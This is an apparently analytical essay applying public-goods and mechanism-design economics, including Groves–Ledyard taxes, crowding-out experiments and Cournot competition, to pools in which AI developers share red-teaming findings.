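With only two possible gains, the VCG scheme would raise 3.1875, which is no longer the most an efficient pool can collect. If the pool shares efficiently, a low-gain developer receives the finding three-quarters of the time, so it will pay at most 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 on average. A high-gain developer could imitate it and keep 3/4 × 3 − 0.75 = 1.5. The pool must leave it at least that much, so it pays at most 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 on average. Since the two gains are equally likely, three developers pay at most 3.375 in total, which is less than the expected cost of efficient release, 7/8 × 4.5 = 3.9375.

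The gap of 0.5625 is three times the 0.1875 that a low-gain developer still lost when the charge was 0.375. An outside sponsor could close the gap by paying each developer 0.1875, regardless of what anyone reported. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) stress in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* that a sponsor cannot avoid the average deficit but can control how much it varies. They note that a version of the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism makes the deficit the same every time.

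### What three developers can achieve without a sponsor

Without a sponsor, the pool has to leave some worthwhile findings unshared. Suppose that if a finding is released, each developer that reported a low gain pays 1, and those that reported high gains split the rest equally. A single high reporter then pays 2.5, two pay 1.75 each, and three pay 1.5 each. No developer pays more than the finding is worth to it, and the payments always add up to 4.5.

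If the pool released every worthwhile finding on these terms, a high-gain developer would expect 1.125 from reporting honestly and 1.5 from claiming a low gain. The pool can remove this incentive to lie by making low reports riskier. When exactly one developer reports a high gain, the pool releases the finding with probability 4/7, and otherwise it follows the efficient rule. Honesty and lying then both yield about 1.07, so a high-gain developer gains nothing by lying.

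No other voluntary and balanced rule does better. To see why, count what each report adds to the money that the pool can raise. A high report counts as 3. A low report counts as −1, because a developer that gets the finding after a low report pays 1, but the pool must then leave 2 more to a high-gain developer, which is equally likely, to stop it from imitating the low one. Subtracting the cost leaves −3.5 when one report is high, 0.5 when two are and 4.5 when all three are. If q is the probability of release in the first case, the pool breaks even on average when

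(3/8)(−3.5)q + (3/8)(0.5) + (1/8)(4.5) = 0,

which gives q = 4/7. The pool makes the sacrifice where it costs least, since a release with one high gain creates only 0.5. Werner Güth and Martin Hellwig derived the general version of this second-best rule in 1986.

Full efficiency is impossible here, but the rule achieves 1.607 of the possible gain of 1.6875, or about 95%. To avoid drawing lots, the developers could agree to release the finding only when at least two of them report high gains. This simpler rule also keeps honest reporting worthwhile, and it achieves 89% of the possible gain.

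### From three developers to a crowd

Larger groups can do far worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. They proved that, with independent types and under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of participants grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient. Rob (1989) had reached a similar conclusion. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, lists what the two results assume: valuations are private and independent, contributions are voluntary, the budget balances, and nobody can be excluded from the benefits.

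This happens because each developer's report matters less in a larger group. A high-gain developer can therefore claim a low gain with almost no risk of stopping the release. As a result, the pool can charge it only a little more than the lowest possible gain, even though the average gain is much higher.

The example shows how quickly this happens. The gains are still 1 or 3, but the holder's loss now rises by 1.5 with each recipient. The average gain of 2 exceeds that loss, so release is nearly always worthwhile in a large group. The table compares efficient release with the best rule that is voluntary, balanced and open to all members.

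| Recipients | Holder's loss | Chance of release if efficient | Chance under the best voluntary rule | Part of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 88% | 71% | 95% |
| 6 | 9 | 89% | 63% | 90% |
| 12 | 18 | 93% | 45% | 67% |
| 24 | 36 | 99% | 27% | 41% |
| 100 | 150 | almost 100% | 2% | 2% |

Half a dozen developers are therefore much closer to the case of three than to the large group in the theorem, so the limit result alone is not a reason to expect failure. The exact percentages, though, depend on the numbers chosen here.

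The result also depends on the cost growing with the group. If the holder's loss stayed at 4.5, five recipients could split it at 0.9 each, which is less than the lowest possible gain, so all of them would agree and the inefficiency would disappear. *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig, 2003) shows that with a fixed cost, the best voluntary rule approaches full efficiency in large groups if the efficient amount of the public good is bounded.

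Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, find the boundary between the two results. When gains can be as low as zero, the most a pool can collect grows with the square root of the number of participants, n. The chance that any one participant's report tips the decision falls roughly as 1/√n, so each participant will pay an amount of that order, and n such payments add up to about √n. If the cost grows more slowly than √n, large groups can be close to efficient. If it grows faster, the probability of provision goes to zero. Replacing the pool's organiser with a business doesn't help when the cost per head is constant. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) finds severe inefficiency in large groups when a profit-maximising firm supplies the public good.

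The loss from sharing a jailbreak or an incident record probably has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of recipients. The burden of legal review, data cleaning and embarrassment at admitting a flaw is about the same whether three or six developers receive the finding. The competitive loss grows with each rival whose product improves, and so does the chance of a leak. New members make the pool easier to finance if the fixed part dominates, but if the competitive part does, a pool that grew from six frontier developers to several dozen model makers would move down the table.

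### When developers' gains move together

The assumption that values are independent is doubtful for AI developers. If their models share a weakness, a developer that gains a lot from a finding has reason to think its rivals will too.

*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows how much correlated information can change this. Residents near a planned factory privately know how much its pollution would bother them, but their views are correlated because they have read the same science. Once a mediator has heard from everyone else, it can predict the last resident's view better than any single resident could. This weakens each resident's bargaining position, and when there are many residents, the decision can be efficient while the budget balances on average.

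The pool makes each developer bet on what the others will report. Each possible report comes with a bet that breaks even on average for a developer of that type and loses money for any other. A high-gain developer that claimed a low gain would have to bet that its rivals will also report low gains, which it expects them not to do. The expected loss deters lying, so the pool doesn't have to pay an information rent. Another participant has to take the other side of the bet, and that participant must not be able to profit by making an honest developer look like a liar. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, prove that with three or more participants the payments can almost always be arranged so that all four requirements hold exactly, provided that no participant has too many possible types compared with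 the others.

I would not expect a pool of developers to run on such bets.

Pesendorfer notes that the stakes become enormous when the correlation is weak, and the scheme relies on participants being risk neutral. The organiser must also know how the gains are distributed, and nobody has such statistics for new jailbreaks. The most natural source of correlation is a common cause, such as a flaw in a widely used training method. Hellwig points out that Kosenok and Severinov's condition fails if the gains are alike only because of one such cause, which leaves open whether the budget can balance exactly.

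### Shutting out developers that report low gains

So far the pool has released each finding to all its members or to none. It could instead withhold a finding from members that report a low gain from it. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, calls anything stored in digital form an almost perfect example of a public good that allows such exclusion, to the extent that copying can be prevented. The paper also lists access to databases as an example.

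When the pool can exclude developers, one that understates its gain risks losing access, so the pool can leave smaller rents to high-gain developers. But an extra copy of the data costs almost nothing, so withholding it from a developer that would gain 1 wastes nearly all of that 1. Dearden describes the choice of mechanism as a trade-off between these two effects.

In the three-developer example, suppose the pool excludes every low reporter and the high reporters split the cost of 4.5. Two high reporters pay 2.25 each, and three pay 1.5 each. A single high reporter cannot cover the cost, so the pool releases nothing. This rule is truthful, voluntary and balanced, but it achieves an expected net gain of only 1.125 out of a possible 1.6875, or two-thirds. A third of the loss comes from not releasing findings when only one developer has a high gain. The rest comes from excluding the third developer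 when the other two pay.

The rule that achieves 95% excludes nobody. In Norman's analysis, the best mechanism takes each participant's gain and adds its contribution to the money the pool can raise, after multiplying that contribution by a weight that reflects how much the pool needs money. It excludes the participant only if the sum is negative. In the example, a low-gain developer has a gain of 1 and a contribution of −1, and the weight is 1/7. The sum is 6/7, so the pool should let the developer in.

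In large groups, whether anything gets shared can depend on whether the pool can exclude members who don't pay. Suppose the holder's loss is 1.2 per recipient in a very large pool. Without exclusion, the pool can collect only about 1 from each member, so it almost never releases anything. If it charges 3 for access, the half of the members with high gains are just willing to pay, which raises 1.5 per member. Norman proves that, as the group grows, the chance of provision under the best rule goes to one if the most profitable fixed fees raise more than the cost, and to zero if they raise less. A simple subscription is then close to the best possible mechanism, though still not efficient. Here it yields a net gain of 0.3 per member out of a possible 0.8.

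A pool would also have to follow through on excluding developers that report low gains. Norman observes that once the organiser has collected the fees, it can increase the total gain by letting everyone in. Members that expect this will report low gains, and the extra revenue disappears. Exclusion is harder for a safety pool than for a toll road, because the pool would have to withhold a known attack from a developer whose users remain exposed to it. Its organisers would find that hard to defend, especially after an incident. Exclusion can also serve as a threat against developers that refuse to join, but this changes their outside option rather than what they report.

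## How much red-teaming gets done: voluntary contributions and the Groves–Ledyard tax

Joining a pool changes how much a developer wants to spend on the red-teaming that produces findings. The analysis so far has left this out, because it took findings as given and covered only whether their holders would share them. To isolate the problem, suppose that the members of a pool share everything they find and lose nothing by doing so. Each still sets its own red-teaming budget, knowing that it will also receive whatever the others find.

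In a simple example, three developers each have 4 units of money to divide between red-teaming and everything else. A developer's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the amount of red-teaming it benefits from. Outside a pool, it benefits only from its own red-teaming, so it does best by spending 2 and keeping 2, for a payoff of 4. Inside a pool, it benefits from the total, G. If the other two spend 1 each, a developer that spends g gets (4 − g)(2 + g), which is largest when g is 1. All three therefore spend 1, which makes G equal to 3 and gives each a payoff of 3 × 3 = 9.

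The pool halves the industry's spending, from 6 to 3, yet each developer benefits from more red-teaming and keeps more money. They would do better still if each spent 2, which would raise G to 6 and each developer's payoff to 12. But a developer that expects the others to spend 2 each would rather spend nothing, which gives it a payoff of 4 × 4 = 16.

The developers would underspend even if they knew one another's budgets and preferences exactly, because each sets its budget in its own interest. A binding contract to spend 2 each would solve the problem if they could check one another's spending. Checking would be hard, since a company can label almost any testing as red-teaming.

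### Voluntary contributions

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed this kind of game in general in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each person divides their wealth between private consumption and a public good, taking the others' contributions as given. Under weak assumptions, the game always has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of contributions at which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The three economists published an improved proof in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992). Because the equilibrium is unique, developers can't drift by luck or custom into a better one in the same game.

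The equilibrium provides too little red-teaming because each developer stops contributing when another dollar of it is worth only a dollar to that developer. In the example, this happens when G is 3 and each developer has 3 left. Another dollar would then be worth about $1 to each of the three developers, or about $3 in total.

The shortfall grows with membership. If n developers have 4 each, G is 4n/(n + 1), while the efficient amount is 2n. Three developers provide half of the efficient amount, and six provide 29%. Going from three to six raises G only from 3 to about 3.4, because each new member's contribution leads the others to cut theirs.

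### Moving money between contributors

Moving money to the developers best placed to spend it has no effect on G, as long as the same developers contribute before and after. The economist Peter Warr showed this in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised the result, which economists call neutrality. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) prove a version with several private goods in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*.

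Suppose 0.5 of wealth moves from the third developer to the first. If the third now gives 0.5 less and the first gives 0.5 more, G is still 3. Each developer chooses as if its budget were its own wealth plus the others' contributions. The first developer's budget was 4 + 2 = 6 and is now 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, so it wants the same G as before. The other two developers' budgets are also unchanged, so nobody has a reason to change their contribution further.

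The argument fails if a developer loses more than it was contributing, because it can't cut its contribution below zero. The table shows how the example changes as the same total wealth of 12 is divided more unequally.

| Wealth | Contributions | G | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 |
| 4.5, 4, 3.5 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 2.67, 0.67, 0 | 3.33 | 11.1, 11.1, 6.7 |
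| 12, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 36, 0, 0 |

When the developers have 5, 4 and 3, the third has just stopped contributing. Any further transfer from it takes money it would have kept, and the recipients spend part of that money on red-teaming, so G rises. In the last row, one developer has all the money and provides the efficient amount because it has no one else to free-ride on.

Because of neutrality, charging developers a small fee to fund red-teaming doesn't increase the total. If the pool charges each of the three equal developers 0.5 and spends the 1.5 on a joint red team, each developer cuts its own budget from 1 to 0.5, and G stays at 3. The fee raises G only if it exceeds the 1 that each developer would have spent anyway. A fee of 2 would raise G to 6, but that amounts to the binding contract again, although the pool could check a payment more easily than it could audit a red-teaming budget.

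Outside money achieves a little more. If a government body such as AISI adds 1, the developers cut their combined spending by 0.75, so G rises to 3.25. This assumes the government's testing is a perfect substitute for the developers' own.

Payments can help if they go from developers that contribute nothing to one that does. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which such a transfer benefits everyone. Suppose one developer has 12 and four smaller ones have 5 each. The large developer spends 6, and the small ones spend nothing and get payoffs of 5 × 6 = 30. If each small developer pays the large one 1, the large one has 16 and spends 8. The small developers then get 4 × 8 = 32, and the large developer's payoff rises from 36 to 64. But a small developer that paid alone would get only 4 × 6.5 = 26, so the four have to agree to pay together. If they also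 don't reveal how much they gain from red-teaming, the agreement faces the difficulties described in the previous section.

### Do contributors really cut back?

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) had groups of three students play a game much like the example. Each student had seven tokens and chose how many to contribute. In the only equilibrium, each would contribute three and earn $0.61 a round. If all three contributed six, each would earn $1.09, but a student who contributed nothing while the other two contributed six would earn $2.10. Other groups played the same game with a compulsory contribution of two tokens per student. If these students reduced their voluntary contributions by the full two tokens, each would add only one to the compulsory amount.

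Students without the tax gave 2.78 tokens on average, close to the inefficient equilibrium. Those with the tax gave 3.35, including the two compulsory tokens. The tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, so 71.5% of it replaced tokens the students would have given anyway. Andreoni reshuffled the groups every four rounds, and in the last round before each reshuffle this share was 84%.

The tax also seemed to encourage some generosity. Taxed students gave four or more tokens in total 39% of the time, compared with 26% for untaxed students. Andreoni suggests that people who like to give may worry less about being exploited when they know everyone else must give something. A pool with a compulsory minimum might have a similar effect, if the people who set red-teaming budgets think this way.

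Later experiments came closer to the theory. In *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, Chan, Godby and colleagues (1998) tested two sizes of compulsory contribution and reshuffled the groups every round. They rejected full crowding-out in only one of their three comparisons, the one most like Andreoni's. In *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that crowding-out was almost complete.

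Outside the laboratory, the effect looks much weaker. Andreoni cites estimates that government grants displace only 5–28% of charitable donations. Donors may enjoy giving, or feel social pressure to give, whether or not the charity needs their money. A company that must justify its budget to shareholders probably behaves more like the laboratory subjects, who played for cash, than like a public radio donor. If so, a joint red-teaming fund would displace much of its members' own spending, but would probably still increase total spending somewhat.

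### How red-teaming differs from a pure public good

The model assumes that red-teaming is equally useful to every developer, whoever pays for it. In practice, a developer tests mainly its own models, with its own safeguards and users in mind. If another company's work is worth only half as much to a developer as its own, each of the three equal developers spends 4/3, so the total is 4 instead of 3. The efficient total is still 6. If the others' work were worth nothing, each would spend 2 and there would be no shortfall.

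The free-rider problem is therefore mildest where pooling is least useful. A developer has good reason to pay for tests of its own filters, even if it must share the results, but less reason to pay for work that helps its rivals almost as much as it helps the developer, such as developing a general method of attack or a large set of test prompts.

Private benefits also weaken neutrality. In the half-value example, moving 0.5 from the third developer to the first leaves total spending at 4, but the first developer now spends a third of a unit more and the third developer spends a third of a unit less. The first ends up with a better-tested model and more money left over, while the third ends up with a less-tested model and less money. Andreoni's earlier theoretical work shows that crowding-out is incomplete when contributors get some private value from contributing.

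The model also adds up contributions as if no two teams ever found the same thing. Suppose all three developers' models have the same flaw. A search costs 2 and finds the flaw with probability 0.6, independently of other searches, and each developer would gain 4 from knowing about it. The first search is worth 2.4 to the developer that runs it, which is more than it costs. A second search helps only if the first fails, so it raises the chance of finding the flaw by just 0.24. This is worth 2.88 to the three developers together, but only 0.96 to the one that runs the search. A third search would be worth only 1.15 to the group, which is less than its cost. The developers will therefore run one search, although two would be efficient.

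This game also has three equilibria, because any of the developers could be the one that searches, and each would prefer it to be someone else. They might all wait, or several might search at once. A pool could reduce this waste by assigning different kinds of attack to different members, which requires coordination but not necessarily payments.

Finally, the model assumes that a richer contributor spends more on the public good. A large developer can usually raise money for anything it expects to be profitable, so its red-teaming budget may depend on the expected return and hardly at all on its wealth. In that case, even a large transfer between developers would not change how much they spend. Outside money would also displace their spending dollar for dollar, up to the amount they would have spent without it.

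If skilled red-teamers are scarce, a larger fund may mostly raise their salaries or move them from one developer to another. Computing power and the time available before a launch could be just as limiting. In these cases, a pool might increase red-teaming more by lending staff or giving members early access to one another's models than by raising more money.

The basic model also assumes that developers know one another's budgets exactly, which they don't. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* shows that when incomes are private, a proportional income tax whose revenue is redistributed equally can raise or lower total contributions, even if the same people contribute. Crowding-out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Neutrality is therefore a useful warning about small transfers, but it does not reliably predict what a particular fund would achieve.

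### The Groves–Ledyard tax

If all three developers have the same wealth and preferences, they can solve the free-rider problem by agreeing that each will pay a third of whatever any of them spends on red-teaming. In the first example, each developer's payoff becomes (4 − G/3)G, which is largest at the efficient amount, G = 6, so nobody has a reason to spend more or less.

Developers that value red-teaming differently will disagree about how much to do. Suppose their budgets depend only on the expected return, and each unit of red-teaming costs 6. When the total is Y units, another unit is worth 10 − Y to the first developer, 7 − Y to the second and 4 − Y to the third. (The third developer's value is negative when Y is above 4, perhaps because further work would mainly help its rivals.) These values add up to 21 − 3Y, which equals the cost of 6 when Y is 5, so the efficient amount is 5 units.

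If each developer pays for the units it adds, the three provide 4 units in total. The first developer buys all of them, because another unit is worth at least its cost of 6 to that developer until Y reaches 4. At that point another unit is worth only 3 to the second developer and nothing to the third, so neither buys any. If they split the cost equally, each pays 2 per unit. The first developer then wants 8 units, the second wants 5 and the third wants 2. If each can add units but not remove any, the first pushes the total up to 8. The three developers' combined net gain is then 24, compared with 36 when the first developer bought everything.

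Ledyard and Groves (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, designed a tax that makes participants choose the efficient amount. Each developer i announces a number m_i, the amount it wants to add to the total, which may be negative. The pool provides Y, the sum of the announcements. With n developers and a cost of k per unit, developer i pays

T_i = kY/n + (γ/2) × [ ((n − 1)/n)(m_i − a_i)² − V_i ].

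Here a_i is the average of the other developers' announcements. V_i measures how much those announcements differ. It is the sum of their squared distances from a_i, divided by n − 2, so the formula needs at least three developers. The penalty parameter γ is a positive number that the pool chooses in advance.

The first term is an equal share of the cost. The squared term charges a developer for announcing a number far from the others' average, whether higher or lower. The last term gives some of this money back without affecting i's incentives, because V_i depends only on what the others announce.

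The rebates make the budget balance. The squared terms, each multiplied by (n − 1)/n, add up to the same amount as the V_i, so the penalties and rebates cancel out across the group and the taxes add up to exactly kY. This holds whatever the developers announce, even if they make mistakes.

The equilibrium is efficient because the developers' values for another unit add up to its cost, k. For another unit, developer i pays k/n as its share of the cost, plus γ((n − 1)/n)(m_i − a_i) because its announcement moves relative to the others' average. In equilibrium, each developer sets its announcement so that this price equals the value of another unit to it. The differences m_i − a_i add up to zero across all the developers, because each announcement is added once directly and subtracted once in total through the others' averages. The prices, and therefore the values, add up to k.

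The table shows the equilibrium of the example when γ is 1.

| | First developer | Second developer | Third developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 4.67 | 1.67 | −1.33 | 5 |
| Value of another unit | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Equal share of the cost | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Penalty minus rebate | 4.5 | −9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Tax | 14.5 | 1 | 14.5 | 30 |
| Benefit from 5 units | 37.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 |
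| Net gain | 23 | 21.5 | −7 | 37.5 |

The penalty raises the first developer's price for another unit from 2 to 5, so that developer no longer wants 8 units. It lowers the third developer's price to −1, so the third developer would pay a larger penalty if it reduced the total further.

But the third developer loses 7 and would refuse to join if it could. A different γ would not change this. If γ is larger, the developers announce nearly the same number and the penalties shrink. When γ is 100, each pays about 10, and the third developer still loses about 2.5 because its benefit is only 7.5.

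The tax also improves little on voluntary spending here. When the first developer bought 4 units alone, the combined net gain was 36, and the tax raises it only to 37.5. The tax mainly changes who pays. The first developer's net gain rises from 8 to 23, while the third developer goes from a gain of 8 to a loss of 7. The improvement would be larger if many developers each valued red-teaming moderately, since none would buy much alone.

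### Finding the equilibrium

The tax works only if the developers reach its Nash equilibrium, and a developer cannot calculate its equilibrium announcement from its own values alone. If another unit were worth 13 − Y to the first developer instead of 10 − Y, the second developer's equilibrium announcement would fall from 1.67 to 1, even though its own values had not changed. In their 1977 paper, Groves and Ledyard assume that participants follow Nash behaviour, and in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (1980) they prove that an equilibrium exists. Neither the assumption nor the proof explains how people who don't know one another's values would find it.

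The developers might find the equilibrium by trial and error. Suppose everyone starts by announcing zero, and in each round each developer gives its best response to the others' previous announcements. With γ at 1, the total jumps to 9, falls to 1.8, rises to about 7.6 and keeps swinging around 5 by smaller amounts. With γ at 100, each developer stays so close to the others' average that the total reaches only about 1.8 after ten rounds. With γ at 3, the total goes straight to 5 and stays there.

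γ also made a large difference in laboratory tests. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, had groups of five students play 25 paid rounds with γ at 1 and another 25 or so with γ at 100. With the low penalty, students chose their equilibrium announcements 38% of the time, and groups provided exactly the efficient amount in 28% of rounds. With the high one, these figures were 80% and 47%.

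The groups still captured 91.1% of the possible gain with the low penalty and 97.7% with the high one. This is partly because the penalties only move money between players, so a wrong announcement reduces the gain only if it changes the total. A pool could therefore do fairly well even if its members never quite reached the equilibrium.

In Chen and Plott's experiment, the students had payoff tables showing how their earnings depended on everyone's choices. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, tested the tax with groups of five students who each knew only their own values. They played 50 rounds with γ at 100, and their announcements came close to the equilibrium. Across the mechanisms Healy tested, players behaved roughly as if they were responding to the average of the last five rounds. Groups that made voluntary contributions also came close to their equilibrium, but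 that equilibrium provides only 1 unit, while the efficient amount is about 4.8.

Other work supports the finding that players' choices can converge under the tax if the penalty is suitable. Chen and Gazzale (2004) describe convergence as robust when the penalty is high. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) summarise the experiments more cautiously, as showing convergence near the equilibrium for some parameter values. Arifovic and Ledyard (2012), in *Individual evolutionary learning with many agents*, report that simulated groups of five learned fastest when the penalty parameter γ was around 50, and more slowly when it was much lower or higher. Data from human subjects supported this pattern. Larger simulated groups learned just as fast if γ rose in proportion to the number of players.

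Developers would have a harder task than the students. The students' values stayed the same from round to round, and each round took a minute or two. A pool that set its red-teaming budget once a year would need decades for as many rounds, and new models and attacks would keep changing what red-teaming was worth. The developers could speed this up by exchanging provisional announcements before paying anything, but then they could make misleading announcements without paying for them.

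### Why the tax does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite

The Groves–Ledyard tax is efficient and balances the budget. This is consistent with the impossibility results, which apply only when participants may refuse to join. Chen and Plott note that the tax can leave a participant worse off. They gave each student some money at the start, and the students signed an agreement to work in the laboratory if they ended with a loss.

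The example with γ at 3 shows that the right to refuse is enough to resolve the apparent conflict. Each developer's best announcement depends only on its own values, because the value of another unit falls at the same rate for all three developers and the pool has set γ to match that rate. The first developer announces 8/3, the second 5/3 and the third 2/3. The tax is then efficient and balanced, and honest behaviour is optimal whatever the others do, but the third developer still loses 4. The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism has the same weakness.

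A mechanism by the economist Mark Walker solves the problem of refusal but depends more heavily on Nash equilibrium. Each participant pays its own price per unit, which it cannot change because the price depends on two other participants' announcements. In equilibrium, this price equals the value of another unit to that participant. The first developer in the example would pay 5 per unit, the second would pay 2, and the third would receive 1. Their total payments for 5 units would be 25, 10 and −5, which add up to the cost of 30. Each would gain a net 12.5 compared with no red-teaming.

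Walker's equilibrium is therefore efficient, balanced and acceptable to everyone, at least when the alternative is no red-teaming. This doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem either, because the theorem concerns people who don't know one another's values, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each participant acts as if it had correctly predicted the others' announcements. The developers have to know or learn one another's values, but the pool's organiser doesn't.

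Players found them hard to learn in practice. In Healy's experiment, play under Walker's mechanism did not settle down, and players often ended up with less than they started with. Healy also reports that Chen and Tang had earlier found the Groves–Ledyard tax significantly more efficient than Walker's mechanism.

Even a version of the tax that reliably converged would not escape the impossibility results, because learning by trial and error assumes that developers respond to past rounds without thinking about future ones. A developer that looked ahead would realise that its announcements affect what its rivals announce later, and might understate its interest in red-teaming to make them pay more. The revelation principle then applies to the whole series of rounds, so if developers may also refuse to join, the series can't achieve more than a single round of honest reports.

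## When a rival's safety gain is the contributor's loss

In the previous section, developers underspent on red-teaming because they could rely on one another's work, but none minded if the others became safer. Companies that compete for the same customers may well mind, because a safer rival can take some of those customers.

In the model of one finding, the loss c included this effect, but we took c as given. To see how c relates to the recipient's gain, we need a model of the market.

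### A market with two developers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use a standard model named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each company decides how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy everything on offer. If two developers sell quantities q_1 and q_2, the first can charge

p_1 = 1 − q_1 − s·q_2

Here s measures how easily customers can substitute one product for the other. It is 0 if the products are unrelated and close to 1 if they are nearly interchangeable. If the first developer's cost per unit is k_1, its profit is (p_1 − k_1)q_1. The second developer's price and profit have the same form. When each chooses its best quantity given the other's, the first sells

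q_1 = (2 − s − 2k_1 + s·k_2) / (4 − s²)

and earns a profit of q_1². This profit falls when the developer's own cost rises and grows when its rival's cost rises. A change in the rival's cost moves the developer's sales by s/2 times as much as an equal change in its own cost, which is 40% as much when s is 0.8 and 47.5% when s is 0.95.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes in a company's cost per unit its losses from accidents caused by its AI system, such as reputational damage and regulatory penalties. A finding that prevents such accidents lowers the cost of every developer that uses it. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the mathematics is the same whether better data improves the product or makes it cheaper to supply.

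### When the follower can pay enough, and when it can't

Suppose one developer, the leader, has a cost of 0.3, and its rival, the follower, has a higher cost because it lacks the leader's findings. If the leader shares everything, the follower's cost falls to 0.3. The table shows two cases. Consumer surplus is the value customers get from the products beyond what they pay.

| | s = 0.8, follower's cost 0.5: before | after | s = 0.95, follower's cost 0.62: before | after |
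|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 0.0886 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 | 0.0563 |
| Follower's profit | 0.0171 | 0.0625 | 0.0009 | 0.0563 |
| Joint profit | 0.1057 | 0.1250 | 0.1135 | 0.1126 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.0840 | 0.1125 | 0.0665 | 0.1098 |
| Total | 0.1898 | 0.2375 | 0.1800 | 0.2224 |

When s is 0.8, sharing lowers the leader's profit by about 0.026, or 29%, and raises the follower's by about 0.045. The leader won't share out of goodwill, but any payment from the follower between these two amounts leaves both better off, so a pool with payments can get the leader to share.

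When s is 0.95, the leader loses 0.0562 and the follower gains 0.0554. The follower can't cover the leader's loss without ending up worse off, even if both companies know all the numbers. A better mechanism would not help, because private information is not the obstacle. If efficiency counts only developers' profits, it is efficient for the leader to keep its findings to itself.

But customers would gain from sharing. Prices would fall from about 0.64 to 0.54, and consumer surplus would rise by 0.043, roughly 50 times the fall in joint profit. An outside sponsor could achieve this gain by paying just 0.001, whereas the findings would stay unshared in a pool that must balance its budget.

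This second case arises only under fairly extreme conditions. In this model, if s is below about 0.83, sharing everything raises joint profit however far behind the follower is. When s is 0.95 and the leader's cost is 0.3, joint profit falls only if the follower's cost is above about 0.615, where the follower makes fewer than one in ten sales. Two frontier developers of similar standing should therefore usually be able to agree on a price. A leader and a struggling newcomer with a nearly identical product would find it harder.

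Selling findings one at a time can also be harder than selling them together. Suppose s is 0.95 and the follower's cost is 0.55. Sharing everything raises joint profit from 0.104 to 0.113, but sharing only enough to close half the gap lowers it to 0.100. At that halfway point, the follower competes seriously enough to push prices down, but its costs are still high. If a pool priced each finding separately, there might be no acceptable price for the early ones, even though the whole collection was worth trading.

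The market model also conflicts with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem's condition that neither side would change its own valuation if it learned the other's. When s is 0.8, the leader loses 0.026 by sharing with a follower whose cost is 0.5, but only 0.012 if the follower's cost is 0.4. The leader can't calculate its own loss without knowing how unsafe the follower's model is, and the follower knows that better than the leader does.

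### Swapping data without payments

Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the companies cannot pay each other. In their basic model, two companies share either all their data or none, and they share only if both expect higher profits. Sharing therefore depends on whether the company with less data has enough to offer.

Under their condition, the smaller company must hold a minimum share of the combined data. If doubling the data halves the part of the cost that data can remove, this minimum is about 24% when s is 0.2, 39% when s is 0.8 and 41% when s is 0.95. If the companies set prices instead of quantities, which makes competition fiercer, the minimum rises to about 48% when s is 0.95. Two companies with equal amounts of data always gain from the exchange.

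Tsoy and Konstantinov also find that companies are more willing to share when the learning task is hard, meaning that costs fall more slowly as data accumulates. Extra data is then still valuable to a company that already has a lot. But the effect can be small. If costs fall with the square root of the amount of data, the minimum share when s is 0.8 drops only from 39% to 37%.

When the companies can share part of their data, the one with less data shares all of it and the one with more shares only a fraction. With s at 0.8, a company with twice as much data as its rival shares about 16% of its data, and one with ten times as much shares about 0.13%. In simulations with three or four companies, the groups that agreed to share also became smaller as the products became more alike.

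These results may explain why an exchange of jailbreaks between a large developer and a small one would be lopsided if neither could pay. They are less informative about which findings the developers would share, because Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that all the companies' data comes from the same source, which makes every record equally useful. In practice, a single universal jailbreak can matter more than thousands of ordinary test results. Tsoy and Konstantinov also leave out reputation.

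### Competition as a reason to invest in safety

Rivalry makes developers less willing to share, but it can make them spend more on safety. Tsoy models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. The provider and the businesses can each pay for more safety training. The provider's training benefits every business, while a business's own training benefits only that business.

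Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Part of each one's return comes from customers it takes from the others, which adds nothing to the industry's total profit. With two businesses, s at 0.8 and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, the formulas imply that each has about 29% more safety data than the industry-wide optimum. The provider may instead invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

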